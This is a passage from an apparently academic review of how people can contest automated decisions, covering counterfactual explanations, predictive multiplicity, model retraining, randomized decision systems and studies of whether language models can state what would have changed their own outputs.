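| Rule | US notice-and-takedown system for online copyright claims | US Fair Credit Billing Act |
| Standard | GDPR right to contest | EU "right to be forgotten" |

Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card issuer must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and it may not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The Act also lists what counts as a billing error, such as a charge for goods that never arrived. A cardholder can use this procedure without knowing anything about the issuer's software. The GDPR sets no comparable steps for contesting an automated decision and does not state when the organisation must reverse the decision. Kaminski and Urban call the GDPR's right to contest "barely articulated".

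Designers can prepare for challenges before a system makes its first decision. They can keep the model version, the input and the decision rules for each case, so that a reviewer can reproduce the result. They can run decisions through an independent second system and send any disagreements to a person. People affected by the system can help choose its data and criteria, appeal as a group, or have someone represent them. If the organisation publishes past appeals, people can compare their treatment with that of others. The reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and more information than the system's own output. Researchers have yet to test many of these measures in practice.

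A reviewer also needs to know what counts as an error. This is simple when the dispute is about goods that never arrived, but much harder when it is about a prediction that someone will not repay a loan.

### Which decisions ought to be overturned

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, try to define such errors. They judge an organisation by its own principles, because they expect most disputes to end in negotiation and few to reach a court. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't observe this in advance. It therefore estimates each applicant's chance of repaying from features such as income, and lends if the estimate is above a threshold. Three decisions can then differ:

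- The normatively correct decision is to lend if the applicant would in fact repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is to lend if *p*(*x*) > τ, where *x* is her true features, *p*(*x*) is the true probability of repayment for people with those features, and τ is the bank's threshold.
- The actual decision replaces *p* with the model's estimate and *x* with the recorded features, and either may be wrong.

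Suppose the threshold is 80%. If 85% of people with an applicant's true features repay, a refusal is epistemically incorrect, whether a bad model or a bad record caused it. If only 70% repay, a refusal is epistemically correct but still normatively incorrect if she is one of those who would repay. Freiesleben and colleagues think an applicant who can prove either kind of error should get the decision reversed. They leave aside objections to the bank's principles, for example that the threshold is too strict or that the model uses race.

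### Why a strange explanation is not enough

People often judge an explanation by rules of thumb. They expect similar applicants to get the same decision, and they do not expect asking for a larger loan to improve an applicant's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on 800 of the 1,000 records in a German credit dataset and found a case that violated both expectations. The model rejected an applicant who asked for a credit of 1,344 but would have accepted her if she had asked for 1,382.

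The paper proves that a counterfactual this close to the applicant shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near her, even though it looks like strong evidence against the refusal. In the paper's artificial counterexample, each person is described only by their true probability of repaying, and the bank should lend to anyone at 0.5 or above. Its faulty model lends to people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 learns that she would have got the loan at, say, 0.26. She is right that two such similar people should get the same decision, but both should be refused, so the model's mistake is approving the imaginary applicant at 0.26.

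Freiesleben and colleagues reach similar results for two other methods. LIME fits a straight-line approximation to the model near the applicant, and may show that a feature counts in the wrong direction. Anchors finds a rule that nearly always leads to the same decision for similar people, and the applicant may know a good reason why that decision is wrong for some of them. In both cases the error may lie in how the model treats someone other than the applicant. The rules of thumb can also be wrong, as when a lender properly treats a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise identical 18-year-old.

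Almost every model makes errors somewhere, so Freiesleben and colleagues consider such conflicts a very weak signal. The conflicts may still be enough for a review, which is all Huang and Grote's triggering standard requires. The decision tree in the credit example was right about only 68% of the test cases, and since 70% of the people in the data were good risks, accepting everyone would have been right slightly more often. A reviewer who looked into the odd answer about 1,382 would have had good reason to stop using the model.

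### Predictive multiplicity

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. One is predictive multiplicity, or disagreement among equally accurate models.

Suppose a lender has two models that each classify 80 of 100 past borrowers correctly, and both accept applicants with at least 80 points. The income model gives two points for every £1,000 of income and one for every year without a missed payment. The history model gives one point for every £1,000 of income and six for every year without a missed payment. A woman who earns £30,000 and has paid on time for ten years scores 70 on the income model and 90 on the history model. The lender refuses her if it happens to use the income model, although that model is no more accurate than the other. The models could disagree about as many as 40 of the 100 past borrowers, because each may be wrong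 about a different 20.

Developers make many choices in training a model, and some are arbitrary, such as the seed for the random numbers. Different choices can produce a different model that is just as good. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to draw a random sample of such models, without regard to the applicant's data, and tell her how they divide on her case. Suppose 65 of 100 would refuse her and 35 would accept her. If she should get the loan, training produces a model that decides her case wrongly about 65% of the time. If she should not, it does so about 35% of the time. The chance of a wrong decision is therefore at least

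min(share of models that accept, share of models that refuse),

which is 35% here. With only a few models, this estimate tends to be too low. If the lender trained only two, the estimate would average about 23%.

The 35% measures how unreliable the training process is for this applicant. It is not the probability that refusing her was wrong, and a reviewer can't use it to determine which decision is right. She has good reason to ask for a human review, but to claim the loan itself she would need a further rule, such as one giving applicants the benefit of the doubt when the models produce different decisions. Even if the models all produced the same decision, that would not prove it right, because they were all trained on the same data.

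### Wrong entries and missing facts

Incorrect entries in the record are stronger evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be told which data the organisation used and to have "what-if" access, which lets them run the model on a limited number of altered inputs they choose. If the applicant's payslips prove that she earns £46,000 and the model accepts her with that income, the lender can defend the refusal only by questioning its own model.

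The result of her query is a valid counterfactual. The paper's criticism therefore applies when an applicant combines a counterfactual with a rule of thumb, and much less when she combines it with proof of an error in her record. Wachter and colleagues had this second use in mind when they proposed counterfactuals as a guide for checking data.

The third kind is overruling evidence, which consists of facts that the model did not take into account and that would change the decision if it did. For example, a student whose essay is flagged by cheating-detection software might produce dated drafts. Yaojun's blood disorder would be another example if it made chronic fatigue less likely in his case. The organisation usually has no model that includes the new fact, so the person has to explain why it matters, and someone with the power to reverse the decision has to weigh it. This kind of evidence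 therefore depends on the review procedure more than the other kinds do.

Freiesleben and colleagues support their case for overruling evidence with a theorem that ideal use of more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. Their proof works if the bank lends to everyone who is more likely than not to repay, but it can fail at other thresholds. Suppose 90 of 100 similar applicants would repay, and the bank lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above 85%. It accepts all 100 and is wrong about 10. New evidence then shows that 50 of them are certain to repay, while only 40 of the other 50 will. The bank now refuses the riskier 50 and is wrong about 40. It may still be better off, since its high threshold implies that one default costs it more than turning away five good borrowers. This is less of a problem in a challenge, because few people will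 submit evidence against themselves.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people may already have rights to all this evidence under the GDPR. This is a broader reading than the Court of Justice needed to adopt in CK's case. They concede that training extra models, opening a system to queries and answering every submission would be expensive and could expose business secrets. They reply that an organisation unable to support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. They also assume that both sides want the correct decision, and leave open who should supply the evidence or mediate when the two sides' interests conflict.

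### What judges did with counterfactuals

Good evidence doesn't help a person contest a decision if the reviewer ignores it. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) reports how eight sitting US state judges responded to counterfactual explanations. The judges had spent between 3 and 26.5 years on the bench, and all worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses nine factors, such as age and earlier convictions, to score a defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial. A separate framework turns the scores into a recommendation to release or detain the defendant.

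The researchers invented defendants based on real cases from a county in Iowa. A judge saw each defendant's charge, risk factors and recommendation, and made a decision while thinking aloud. The judge then saw a list of single changes to the defendant's profile that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient, and could revise the decision. The judges completed an average of 4.4 cases in sessions of about an hour.

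At first the judges took the hypothetical changes for real ones. Several asked what the new pending charge was, or how a defendant could have become both more and less risky. Once they understood that nothing about the defendant had changed, they ignored the counterfactuals and kept their decisions. After seeing this in the first four judges, Yacoby and colleagues gave the other four a live presentation on what counterfactuals mean and how a judge might use them. Nearly all of these judges could explain the idea correctly, but they also ignored the counterfactuals when deciding cases.

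One judge could imagine using counterfactuals. If one small change moved the recommendation by several steps, the judge would ask why the tool was so sensitive. The judge also thought a counterfactual might be useful in a hearing where lawyers could explain, for example, why a defendant had missed a court date years ago and how his life had changed since.

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is part of the reason. Judges often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but the explanations showed what the tool would have recommended for someone with a different criminal history. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one way of displaying counterfactuals on a small sample, and that people describe their own reasoning poorly.

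The study offers only indirect evidence about reviewers of contested decisions. The judges were making first decisions, with advice they were free to reject. Nobody had told them that an entry was wrong, so it was reasonable to think that a hypothetical conviction had no bearing on the real defendant. A loan reviewer who receives a counterfactual with payslips has a much clearer reason to use it. But the judges' initial confusion is a warning for any review procedure, because a reviewer who mistakes a hypothetical debt for a real one could make the applicant's position worse.

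### The reply from defenders of explanations

A reviewer who receives the same record and the same score as the original system may repeat its decision. People also tend to trust machine decisions too much, which can make them less receptive to challenges. In the example of the bank and the credit union, the credit union's reviewer finds the missing job only because the procedure requires him to talk to the applicant about her record. If he had only read the file, he would have seen an income of £30,000 and refused her again.

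Mostowy (2022) draws on due process and cross-examination to argue that Article 22 requires an explanation after the decision, and recommends counterfactual and experimentation-based explanations. Cross-examination lets a party test a witness's account by asking questions, and an applicant who can vary a system's inputs can test it similarly. She could also do this in an internal appeal or a workplace dispute, long before she could use a court's powers to obtain evidence.

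Supporters of strong procedures mostly agree that people need information. *Challenging the Machine*, on contestability in US government systems, includes the right to know why the government made a decision, and notes that the Supreme Court requires notice that people can understand. Kaminski and Urban warn that people will be unable to challenge decisions meaningfully if transparency and notice are poor. On the other side, Wachter and colleagues accept that an applicant's chances depend on who makes the new decision.

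The main disagreement is about who should have to find the error. Wachter and colleagues give the applicant a counterfactual and expect her to compare it with what she knows. On the procedural view, the organisation has to justify the decision even if she has found nothing wrong. The difference matters most to people whose records are correct but whom the model has misjudged. It also affects whether an organisation should spend a limited budget on better explanations or on reviewers with the time and authority to investigate.

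Researchers could settle part of this question by giving loan reviewers a set of appeals, some with known errors, and comparing how many errors they correct when applicants have received counterfactuals and when they have not. They could then repeat the comparison with reviewers who must check the record with each applicant. If those reviewers corrected nearly all the errors whether or not applicants had received counterfactuals, the counterfactuals would add little.

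## What contesting by counterfactual assumes about the decision system

An applicant who relies on a counterfactual has to connect it with the decision she is contesting. The woman with the missing second job argues that the lender recorded an income of £30,000 when she was earning £46,000, that its system would have accepted her at £45,000, and that the refusal was therefore a mistake. Her argument relies on six assumptions about the system:

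- The input is a list of values that can each be right or wrong.
- The same input always gets the same output.
- Irrelevant differences between inputs do not change the output.
- Someone can still run the system that made the decision.
- The counterfactual that the organisation reports is true of that system.
- The distance measure is sensible, so that the explanation names facts worth checking.

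Scoring software with a dozen fields and fixed weights can meet all six, but any of them can fail.

### How the assumptions fail

An applicant can use a payslip to prove that an income entry is wrong, but she cannot contest the tone of a covering letter this way. If a recruiter's software rejects her letter but would have accepted a warmer one, she cannot object that the file contains the wrong tone, because the letter is exactly what she wrote. Wachter and colleagues' definition assumes that the system's inputs are values, since it compares the scores for two sets of values while holding all other variables constant. They discuss an earlier method for documents, by David Martens and Foster Provost, which looks for words whose removal would stop software from classifying a website as "adult". This method treats a text as a list of words, each present or absent, and Wachter and colleagues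 object that it does not easily extend to adding words.

Some systems use chance on purpose. A lender might accept a few random applicants below its cut-off to find out whether they repay, so the same application could be refused on one run and accepted on the next. Language models can also vary this way, because they draw each word of an answer at random. The formula used by Wachter and colleagues requires the same input to get the same output, because *f*(*x′*) stands for a single number, though they never state this requirement.

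Contesting a decision by counterfactual assumes that the people testing it know which variables the system uses. Suppose a lender's model gives slightly fewer points to people who type their names in capital letters. A clerk corrects an applicant's income and retypes the form in lower case, and the system accepts her. Neither the lender nor the applicant can tell whether the income or the lettering made the difference. The definition requires keeping all other variables constant, but this prevents the problem only if the clerk knows that lettering is one of them. The 2017 paper leaves this assumption implicit for loan forms, although it acknowledges the problem for images, where changes too small to see can alter the output.

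The lender may also have overwritten its January model when it retrained in February. If so, nobody can run the correct income through the system that refused her. Wachter and colleagues say explicitly that contesting a decision this way requires the model that made it, which is why they ask for audit logs.

A reported counterfactual may be false because it comes from something other than the system that made the decision. An employee may guess it, or software may compute it from a simplified copy of the model. If a lender reports that an income of £45,000 would have been enough when its system required £50,000, an applicant who then sends payslips for £46,000 will be refused again. Wachter and colleagues compute the counterfactual from the model itself, so it is true if the search succeeds. They assume, without saying so, that the organisation will report it honestly.

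They call their distance measure a sensible first choice, to be refined for each task, and leave the question of appropriate measures to future research. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, show how arbitrary the choice can be. One lender's training data might make $5,000 of yearly income equivalent to one year in a job, while a competitor's data make it $10,000. Suppose both lenders would accept an applicant who had either $8,000 more income or one more year in her job. The first lender counts the income change as 1.6 and the extra year as 1, so its explanation names the smaller change, her employment. The competitor counts the income change as 0.8, so its explanation names her income. If her income was recorded wrongly, only the competitor's explanation will direct her to the error.

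### Which challenge needs which assumption

The grounds on which people contest decisions do not all depend on the same assumptions. The table covers the three main grounds: the data are wrong, the decision used an inadmissible feature, or the decision relied on a pattern that does not fit the person.

| Assumption | Wrong data | Inadmissible feature | Poor fit to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values can be right or wrong | Essential | Not needed | Not needed |
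| Same input, same output | To show that the error mattered | Essential | To show that the fact mattered |
| Irrelevant differences do not matter | To show that the error mattered | Essential | To show that the fact mattered |
| Someone can still run the old system | To show that the error mattered | To test further features | Of little use |
| The reported counterfactual is true | To show that the error mattered | Essential | To show that the fact mattered |
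| The distance measure is sensible | To find the error | To bring the feature to light | To bring the fact to light |

Someone whose data is wrong can prove the error with evidence that does not depend on the system. Her payslips, for example, can show that her recorded income is wrong even if the counterfactual that led her to check it was false. To get the decision reversed as well as the record corrected, she must also show that the error changed the decision, and for that she needs the other assumptions.

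In a complaint about an inadmissible feature, the counterfactual is the evidence. Nora, the loan applicant in Kasirzadeh and Smart's example, claims that she would have been offered a loan if the lender had recorded a different ethnicity, not that the recorded one is wrong. If the system's output varies from run to run, or if changing the spelling of her street also produces an offer, the lender can reply that the new result had nothing to do with ethnicity.

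Yaojun, the vegan with an inherited blood disorder, needs the counterfactual only to learn that his diet counted against him. Rerunning the old model would not resolve his case, because the model has no input for his disorder.

### The hidden assumptions of Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan

Barocas and colleagues argue that counterfactuals and the principal reasons required by American credit law both depend on four assumptions that their advocates easily overlook. The paper is mostly about recourse, but some of its points also apply to people who contest decisions.

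Advocates assume that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. A refused applicant who needs a higher income might move to a better-paid job. If the lender also considers length of employment, the move resets that figure to zero, and she may be refused again even at the income the counterfactual specified. If she waits for a pay rise instead, her length of employment grows in the meantime, and a smaller rise may be enough. Someone correcting a record does not have to take any such action, but errors can also occur together. A lender that missed a whole job may also have recorded the wrong working hours, so the 2017 paper's assumption that errors are independent will not always hold.

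Developers also make features comparable using only the training data. The spread of incomes among past borrowers does not measure how much money, effort or time a particular person would need to raise her income by £5,000. It also does not measure how likely her recorded income is to be wrong, which she would want to know when checking her record.

Another assumption is that features matter only to the decision at hand. Someone about to take a job with better health insurance has good reason to ignore advice to stay with her current employer to get a loan. To give her suitable advice, the lender would have to know about her health, her family and her plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade her privacy to respect her choices. Challenging a past decision avoids the problem, since she does not have to change anything in her life.

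The remaining assumptions are that the model is monotonic, has only two outcomes and is stable over time. In a monotonic model, moving a feature in the recommended direction never reduces a person's chances. But a model might instead learn to score people with two to four years in their job higher than those with five or more. Contesting a decision can also require monotonicity, as Mittelstadt's tax-bracket example showed.

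Lenders also set interest rates, so their decisions have more than two outcomes. A borrower who received a loan at 12% and suspects an error in her record needs to know what would have led to a lower rate, and learns little from being told what would have led to a refusal. The lender chooses which rate to use as the alternative in its explanation, and Barocas and colleagues warn that it could choose the most profitable one. They want the law to at least require organisations to disclose how they generate explanations.

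### The past system and the future system

Models often change over time. Lenders, for example, retrain them when a recession begins or when borrowers adapt their behaviour to earlier explanations. Retraining affects recourse and contesting differently.

If a lender refused a woman in January and she reapplies in October, she needs to know *f*_Oct(*x′*), the October system's output for her new circumstances. The January counterfactual helps her only if the October system resembles the January one, or if the lender still applies the January model to her. If she instead contests the January refusal, she needs to know *f*_Jan(*x′*), what the January system would have returned for her correct record. Later retraining can't change that answer, but the lender can make it impossible to find by deleting the January model.

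Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often retraining invalidates counterfactual advice. They trained a model on one set of data and computed a counterfactual for each person it rejected. They then trained a second model of the same type, with the same settings, on newer or different data, and counted how many of the counterfactuals it rejected. They used bail records from 1978 and 1980, school records from Jordan and Kuwait, and a German credit dataset before and after other researchers corrected it. The table gives the percentage of counterfactuals that the second model rejected when they were computed with the search method of Wachter and colleagues.

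| Type of model | Bail, 1978 to 1980 | Schools, Jordan to Kuwait | German credit, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.29 | 65.96 | 3.9 |
| Random forest | 0.71 | 76.47 | 36.82 |
| Boosted trees | 0.46 | 57.14 | 23.72 |
| Support vector machine | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Smaller neural network | 91.38 | 50 | No counterfactuals found |
| Larger neural network | 0.13 | 30.3 | 0 |

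The bail results are the most relevant to ordinary updates, because the two data sets have more than 8,000 records each and are only two years apart. Logistic regression classified about 95% of cases correctly in both years, yet nearly all the advice from the first model failed under the second. The advice from boosted trees almost always remained valid. The school data are much weaker evidence, because they cover fewer than 130 students per country and a lender would not normally replace a model trained in one country with one trained in another. The results vary too much to support any general rate of failure, but they show that a lender cannot infer from a model's accuracy that its advice will last.

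The same figures show why a reviewer needs the old model. Every one of these counterfactuals about 1978 decisions was true of the first model, but a reviewer who had only the 1980 logistic regression to check them against would have wrongly dismissed 98% of them.

A minimal counterfactual is especially fragile because it lies at the decision boundary. If the required income rises from £45,000 to £45,500, an applicant who has reached exactly £45,000 fails. Rawal and colleagues calculate the risk for a straight boundary that moves against applicants by a distance δ. If the counterfactuals lie at varying distances beyond the old boundary, following an exponential distribution with mean 1/ρ, the share that fails is

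1 − exp(−ρδ).

If counterfactuals lie £500 beyond the decision boundary on average and the boundary moves by £500, about 63% fail. Advice to make a larger change is safer but harder for the applicant to follow.

Ferrario and Loi call such failures "unfortunate counterfactual events", according to *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023). Several researchers have tried to prevent them with robust counterfactuals, which are likely to remain valid when the model changes. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced ROAR, a method for finding them, and tested it on lending and education data.

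In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) compared ROAR and two similar methods in 7,020 runs on 39 datasets. They define a robust counterfactual as the closest input that a randomly chosen successor model would accept with at least a given probability *p*. In most datasets, advice that more often stayed valid under a successor model also directed people towards regions of the training data where favourable outcomes were common. These regions tend to reflect the behaviour of the majority, and the advice increased disparities between groups in how much people had to change.

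Ganesh and colleagues object that the usual definition makes the applicant responsible for keeping the advice valid. The lender could instead train several equally good models and deploy one under which its earlier advice is still valid. If each new model independently has probability *p* of accepting the applicant, the chance that at least one of *k* models accepts her is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, or about 94% for *p* = 0.6 and three models. A lender has to use one model for everybody, so the researchers chose the one that kept the most advice valid. Choosing from ten models helped most when about half the advice would otherwise have stayed valid, and very little when almost none would have.

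Robust counterfactuals are worse for contesting. Suppose the lender adds a safety margin and tells the applicant that she needed £52,000, although its system would have accepted her at £45,000. She actually earned £46,000, so she will conclude that correcting her record would not have changed the refusal, and she may drop a challenge that she would have won. An organisation that wants to support both contesting and reapplying has to give two figures, the boundary it applied and a safer target.

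### A system that decides partly by chance

Suppose a lender's system rejects an applicant's file in 90% of runs when her recorded income is £30,000, and in 40% of runs when it is £45,000 and everything else is the same. Each run is independent. The lender ran her file once, with £30,000, and refused her. She can prove she was earning £45,000.

If a reviewer runs the corrected file once, the probability of an acceptance is 60%. The usual test of validity therefore fails on four runs in ten, even though neither the system nor the file has changed.

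When a decision system is partly random, an acceptance after the applicant's income is corrected is only weak evidence that income matters. If the system rejects her file 90% of the time at £30,000 and accepts it 60% of the time at £45,000, it will reject the first version and accept the second in 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of paired runs. A system that ignored income and accepted half of all files at random would produce the same pair 25% of the time, so seeing the pair only about doubles the odds in favour of the first system over the second. The applicant could also succeed even if her record contained no error. If the lender let her demand ten new runs of the file at £30,000, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

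Ten runs of each version are much more informative. The most likely result is one acceptance at £30,000 and six at £45,000. If income made no difference, at least six of the seven acceptances would fall at the higher income only about 3% of the time. A reviewer would have fairly good evidence that the wrong entry harmed the applicant's chances.

The same ten runs give only a rough idea of how much it harmed them. With six acceptances in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance rate runs from 26% to 88%. About one time in six, the ten runs at £45,000 would include more rejections than acceptances. A reviewer would need about 370 runs to estimate the rate to within five percentage points.

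If the software saved the random number behind the original decision, the reviewer could reuse it with the corrected income and get a definite answer. However, that answer would depend partly on an arbitrary choice about how the program uses the number. Suppose the acceptance rate is 0.1 at £30,000 and 0.6 at £45,000, and the software accepts a file if a random number between 0 and 1 is below the rate. The refusal at £30,000 means the number was at least 0.1, so the chance that it was below 0.6 and the corrected file succeeds is 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. Another program might accept numbers above 0.9 at £30,000 and numbers below 0.6 at £45,000. Its acceptance rates would be identical, but the corrected file's chance of success would be 0.6/0.9, or about 67%.

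### "Would", "might" and probability

Suppose the lender nevertheless writes to the applicant, "You would have been approved with an income of £45,000." Philosophers have long debated whether such a sentence can be true. On David Lewis's analysis, it is true only if the system approves her in all the closest possible worlds where her record reads £45,000. The system approves her in some of those worlds and refuses her in others, depending on the random draw, so the sentence is false. For the same reason, it is also false that the system would have refused her at that income.

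Lewis defines "might" in terms of "would", so the system might have approved the applicant if it is false that it would not have approved her. By this definition, the system might have approved her and might also have refused her, and neither fact gives her much of an argument.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argues from the same conflict that most counterfactuals are, strictly speaking, false. One example is the claim that a glass would have fallen if someone had let go of it. If physics involves chance, there was a tiny probability that the glass would have done something else. Hájek concludes that because the glass might not have fallen, it is false that it would have fallen.

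This argument does not apply to a counterfactual about a deterministic system, because the altered input has only one possible output. A promise about the applicant's future is more vulnerable to it, because chance may affect her life even if it does not affect the software.

Lewis later allowed that "might" can also mean only that an outcome would have had some chance of happening. On this reading, it can be true both that the glass would have fallen and that it might not have. He also suggested that some freak outcomes make a world less similar to the actual one, so they do not count against a "would" statement. This may keep the statement about the glass true, but a refusal that happens in 40% of runs is too common to count as a freak outcome. Robert Stalnaker, who developed a rival theory, would say that it is indeterminate whether the system would have approved her, so she still could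 not truly say that it would have.

A better reply restates the claim in terms of probability. If the record had read £45,000, the probability of approval would have been 60% instead of 10%. This is true in the example because the system has those acceptance rates however a particular draw turns out. Hájek himself accepts that false counterfactuals usually have true probabilistic counterparts, such as that the glass would very probably have fallen. A reviewer can also test the restated claim by running the system many times.

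A rise in the applicant's chance of approval from 10% to 60% should easily be enough to trigger a review under Huang and Grote's more lenient standard. None of these arguments provides a rule for deciding whether it is also enough to reverse the refusal. The lender might owe her a loan because approval was more likely than not, or it might owe her only a new run on the correct file, which would still refuse her four times in ten.

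The lender could avoid much of the difficulty in future by running each file 101 times and following the majority. At £45,000 it would then approve the applicant about 98% of the time, and at £30,000 almost never. But this procedure would differ from the single run that refused her, so its result could not show what that run would have produced with the correct income.

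## Whether language models can say what would have changed their decisions

A lender that uses a language model to assess applications can get a counterfactual explanation by asking the model what would have led to the opposite decision. The model's answer, called a self-generated counterfactual, takes one extra run and none of the searching that Wachter and colleagues designed for numerical models. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have changed the prediction, and the model answers that it would have predicted a low risk if his blood pressure had been 110.

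To check whether a language model's counterfactual is valid, someone has to run the model on the changed data in a new prompt that leaves out the earlier conversation. Chris Russell, who helped propose counterfactual explanations in 2017, and other researchers ran this test on seven large language models.

### Seven models on three complete datasets

Mayne and colleagues built three small datasets, each containing every combination of values for a few attributes. The income dataset covers ages from 17 to 96 and 24 levels of education, which makes 80 × 24 = 1,920 people, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000. The second dataset contains 1,600 houses, and the model predicts whether each is worth more or less than $1.5 million. The third contains 1,936 patients, and the model predicts whether each has heart disease.

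The researchers first ran each model on every case in a separate prompt. This gave them its complete decision boundary, so they could check whether a counterfactual was valid and which one was minimal. The accuracy of the model's income predictions didn't matter, because they compared its replies only with its own predictions.

Their distance measure, Gower's distance, divides the change in each entry by that entry's full range and takes the average:

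*d*(*x*, *x′*) = (1/*p*) Σₖ |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / rangeₖ,

where *p* is the number of entries. The result runs from 0 for identical cases to 1 for opposite corners of the dataset.

In one version of the test, the model had to revise the data so that its answer would have been different. The replies were nearly always valid (97.14% on average for the income data), but they matched the minimal counterfactual in only 2.89% of cases, averaged over all models and datasets. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid reply every time, yet on the income data it went beyond the minimal counterfactual by 0.16 on average, equivalent to about 25 years of age. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) 46% of the time.

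In the other version, the prompt asked for the smallest change that would alter the answer and explained how to measure it. Average validity on the income data fell to 36.30%. The share of exact minimal counterfactuals across all datasets rose to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset. The table gives the percentage of valid replies in this version.

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
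|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 50 | 15 | 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 11 | 13 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 10 | 21 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67 | 18 | 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52 | 19 | 19 |
| o3 | 50 | 40 | 32 |

Most of the invalid replies changed too little to alter the decision. The valid ones were usually close to the smallest change that would. On the income data, o3's valid replies were within about three years of age of that minimum on average. Models that write out their reasoning before answering, such as o3 and the DeepSeek models, had no consistent advantage.

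The pattern held when the researchers raised the temperature to 1 for the models that allowed it. With Llama 3.3 70B, they also tried twenty wordings of each request and three other distance measures, including the weighted Manhattan distance that Wachter and colleagues prefer. None of these changes led to replies that were both valid and minimal.

### Whether the boundary itself was unstable

If a model's predictions changed with the wording of the question, a counterfactual could be valid under one wording and invalid under another. Mayne and colleagues tested this for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, on the income data. They used o3 to write 50 versions of the income question and ran the model on each at a temperature of 1. Its predictions were steady except in a narrow band around the decision boundary. Of the counterfactuals that were invalid under the original wording, 91.4% were invalid under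 all 50 versions.

An unstable boundary therefore explains few of this model's failures on these data. But the 91.4% covers only replies that had already failed, so it doesn't show how many successful replies would also have succeeded under a different wording. Minimal counterfactuals lie in or next to the unstable band, so rewording the instructions can make them false, much as retraining can. If the model predicts a high income from the age of 31 under one wording and from 33 under another, the minimal counterfactual "had you been 31" is true only under the first.

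### Why the replies miss

A model might fail because it cannot calculate the distance. To test this, the researchers asked each model 1,000 times which of four houses was closest to a given one. The three reasoning models were right in 98% to 100% of trials and the others in 58% to 72%. Poor arithmetic could explain some of the weaker models' errors, but not o3's.

The researchers also read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote about house prices. These texts covered what generally makes a house expensive, as if another program had set the price, and did not address what the model itself would answer for the revised house. The researchers then gave the model a six-step procedure that required it to predict its own answer for at least five candidates. Validity rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, and the valid replies were slightly further from the minimal change.

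Mayne and colleagues suggest that the reason is training, which rewards a model for predicting text and solving problems but not for predicting how it would answer in a separate conversation. They leave open whether different training could fix this. Their reading of the reasoning texts is limited evidence, since researchers dispute how far such texts reflect the computation that produces an answer. If their reading is right, a self-generated counterfactual about a house price draws mostly on general knowledge about houses rather than knowledge of how the model would answer.

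### Other tasks and larger models

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One of their six datasets consists of 70 decisions about people, such as whether someone should get a loan. Six of the models produced a counterfactual for most of these cases. A counterfactual was valid if the model gave the intended new decision when it saw the revised case in a fresh context, and the share that were valid ranged from 33% for Llama 3.1 8B to 90% for Llama 3.3 70B. On school mathematics problems, no model exceeded 13%. In one case, a Llama model correctly answered 16 and was then asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26 when given that problem in a fresh context.

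The researchers also had the models judge the revised inputs within the original conversation. On census records, 99% of the counterfactuals from Mistral Small 24B appeared valid this way, compared with 53% in a fresh context. A caseworker who asks in the same chat whether the model would accept an applicant with a different income may therefore get a yes, even if the model would reject a new application with that income.

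In the first version of their paper, Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tend to produce valid counterfactuals more often. But in their table, the larger model of a family has the higher rate of valid counterfactuals in 12 of 18 comparisons.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that larger models were much more likely to produce counterfactuals that changed their own verdicts. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on judging film reviews and on deciding whether one statement follows from another. For film reviews, the share of counterfactuals that changed the model's verdict rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. Across all settings, each doubling in size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage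 points.

Kalyvas and colleagues asked for minimal changes in their prompts, as in the test where o3 and the others did badly. They measure how much of the original text remains, but they do not claim that the edits are the smallest possible. Film reviews are probably easier because replacing "dull" with "enjoyable" usually moves a review well past the boundary between negative and positive. The paper's example starts with a review that calls a film dull, predictable and unable to engage its audience. The revised review calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Every criticism has changed, so a reader cannot tell which of them made the verdict negative.

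They also tried having the model first list the words responsible for its verdict and then edit only those. The edits usually overlapped more with the words that people had marked as important, but they did not change the verdict more reliably. So an explanation can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. The self-explanations largely agreed with human judgment but did not fully reflect the models' decision process, and some of the counterfactuals left the prediction unchanged.

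### Newer models explaining another system's refusals

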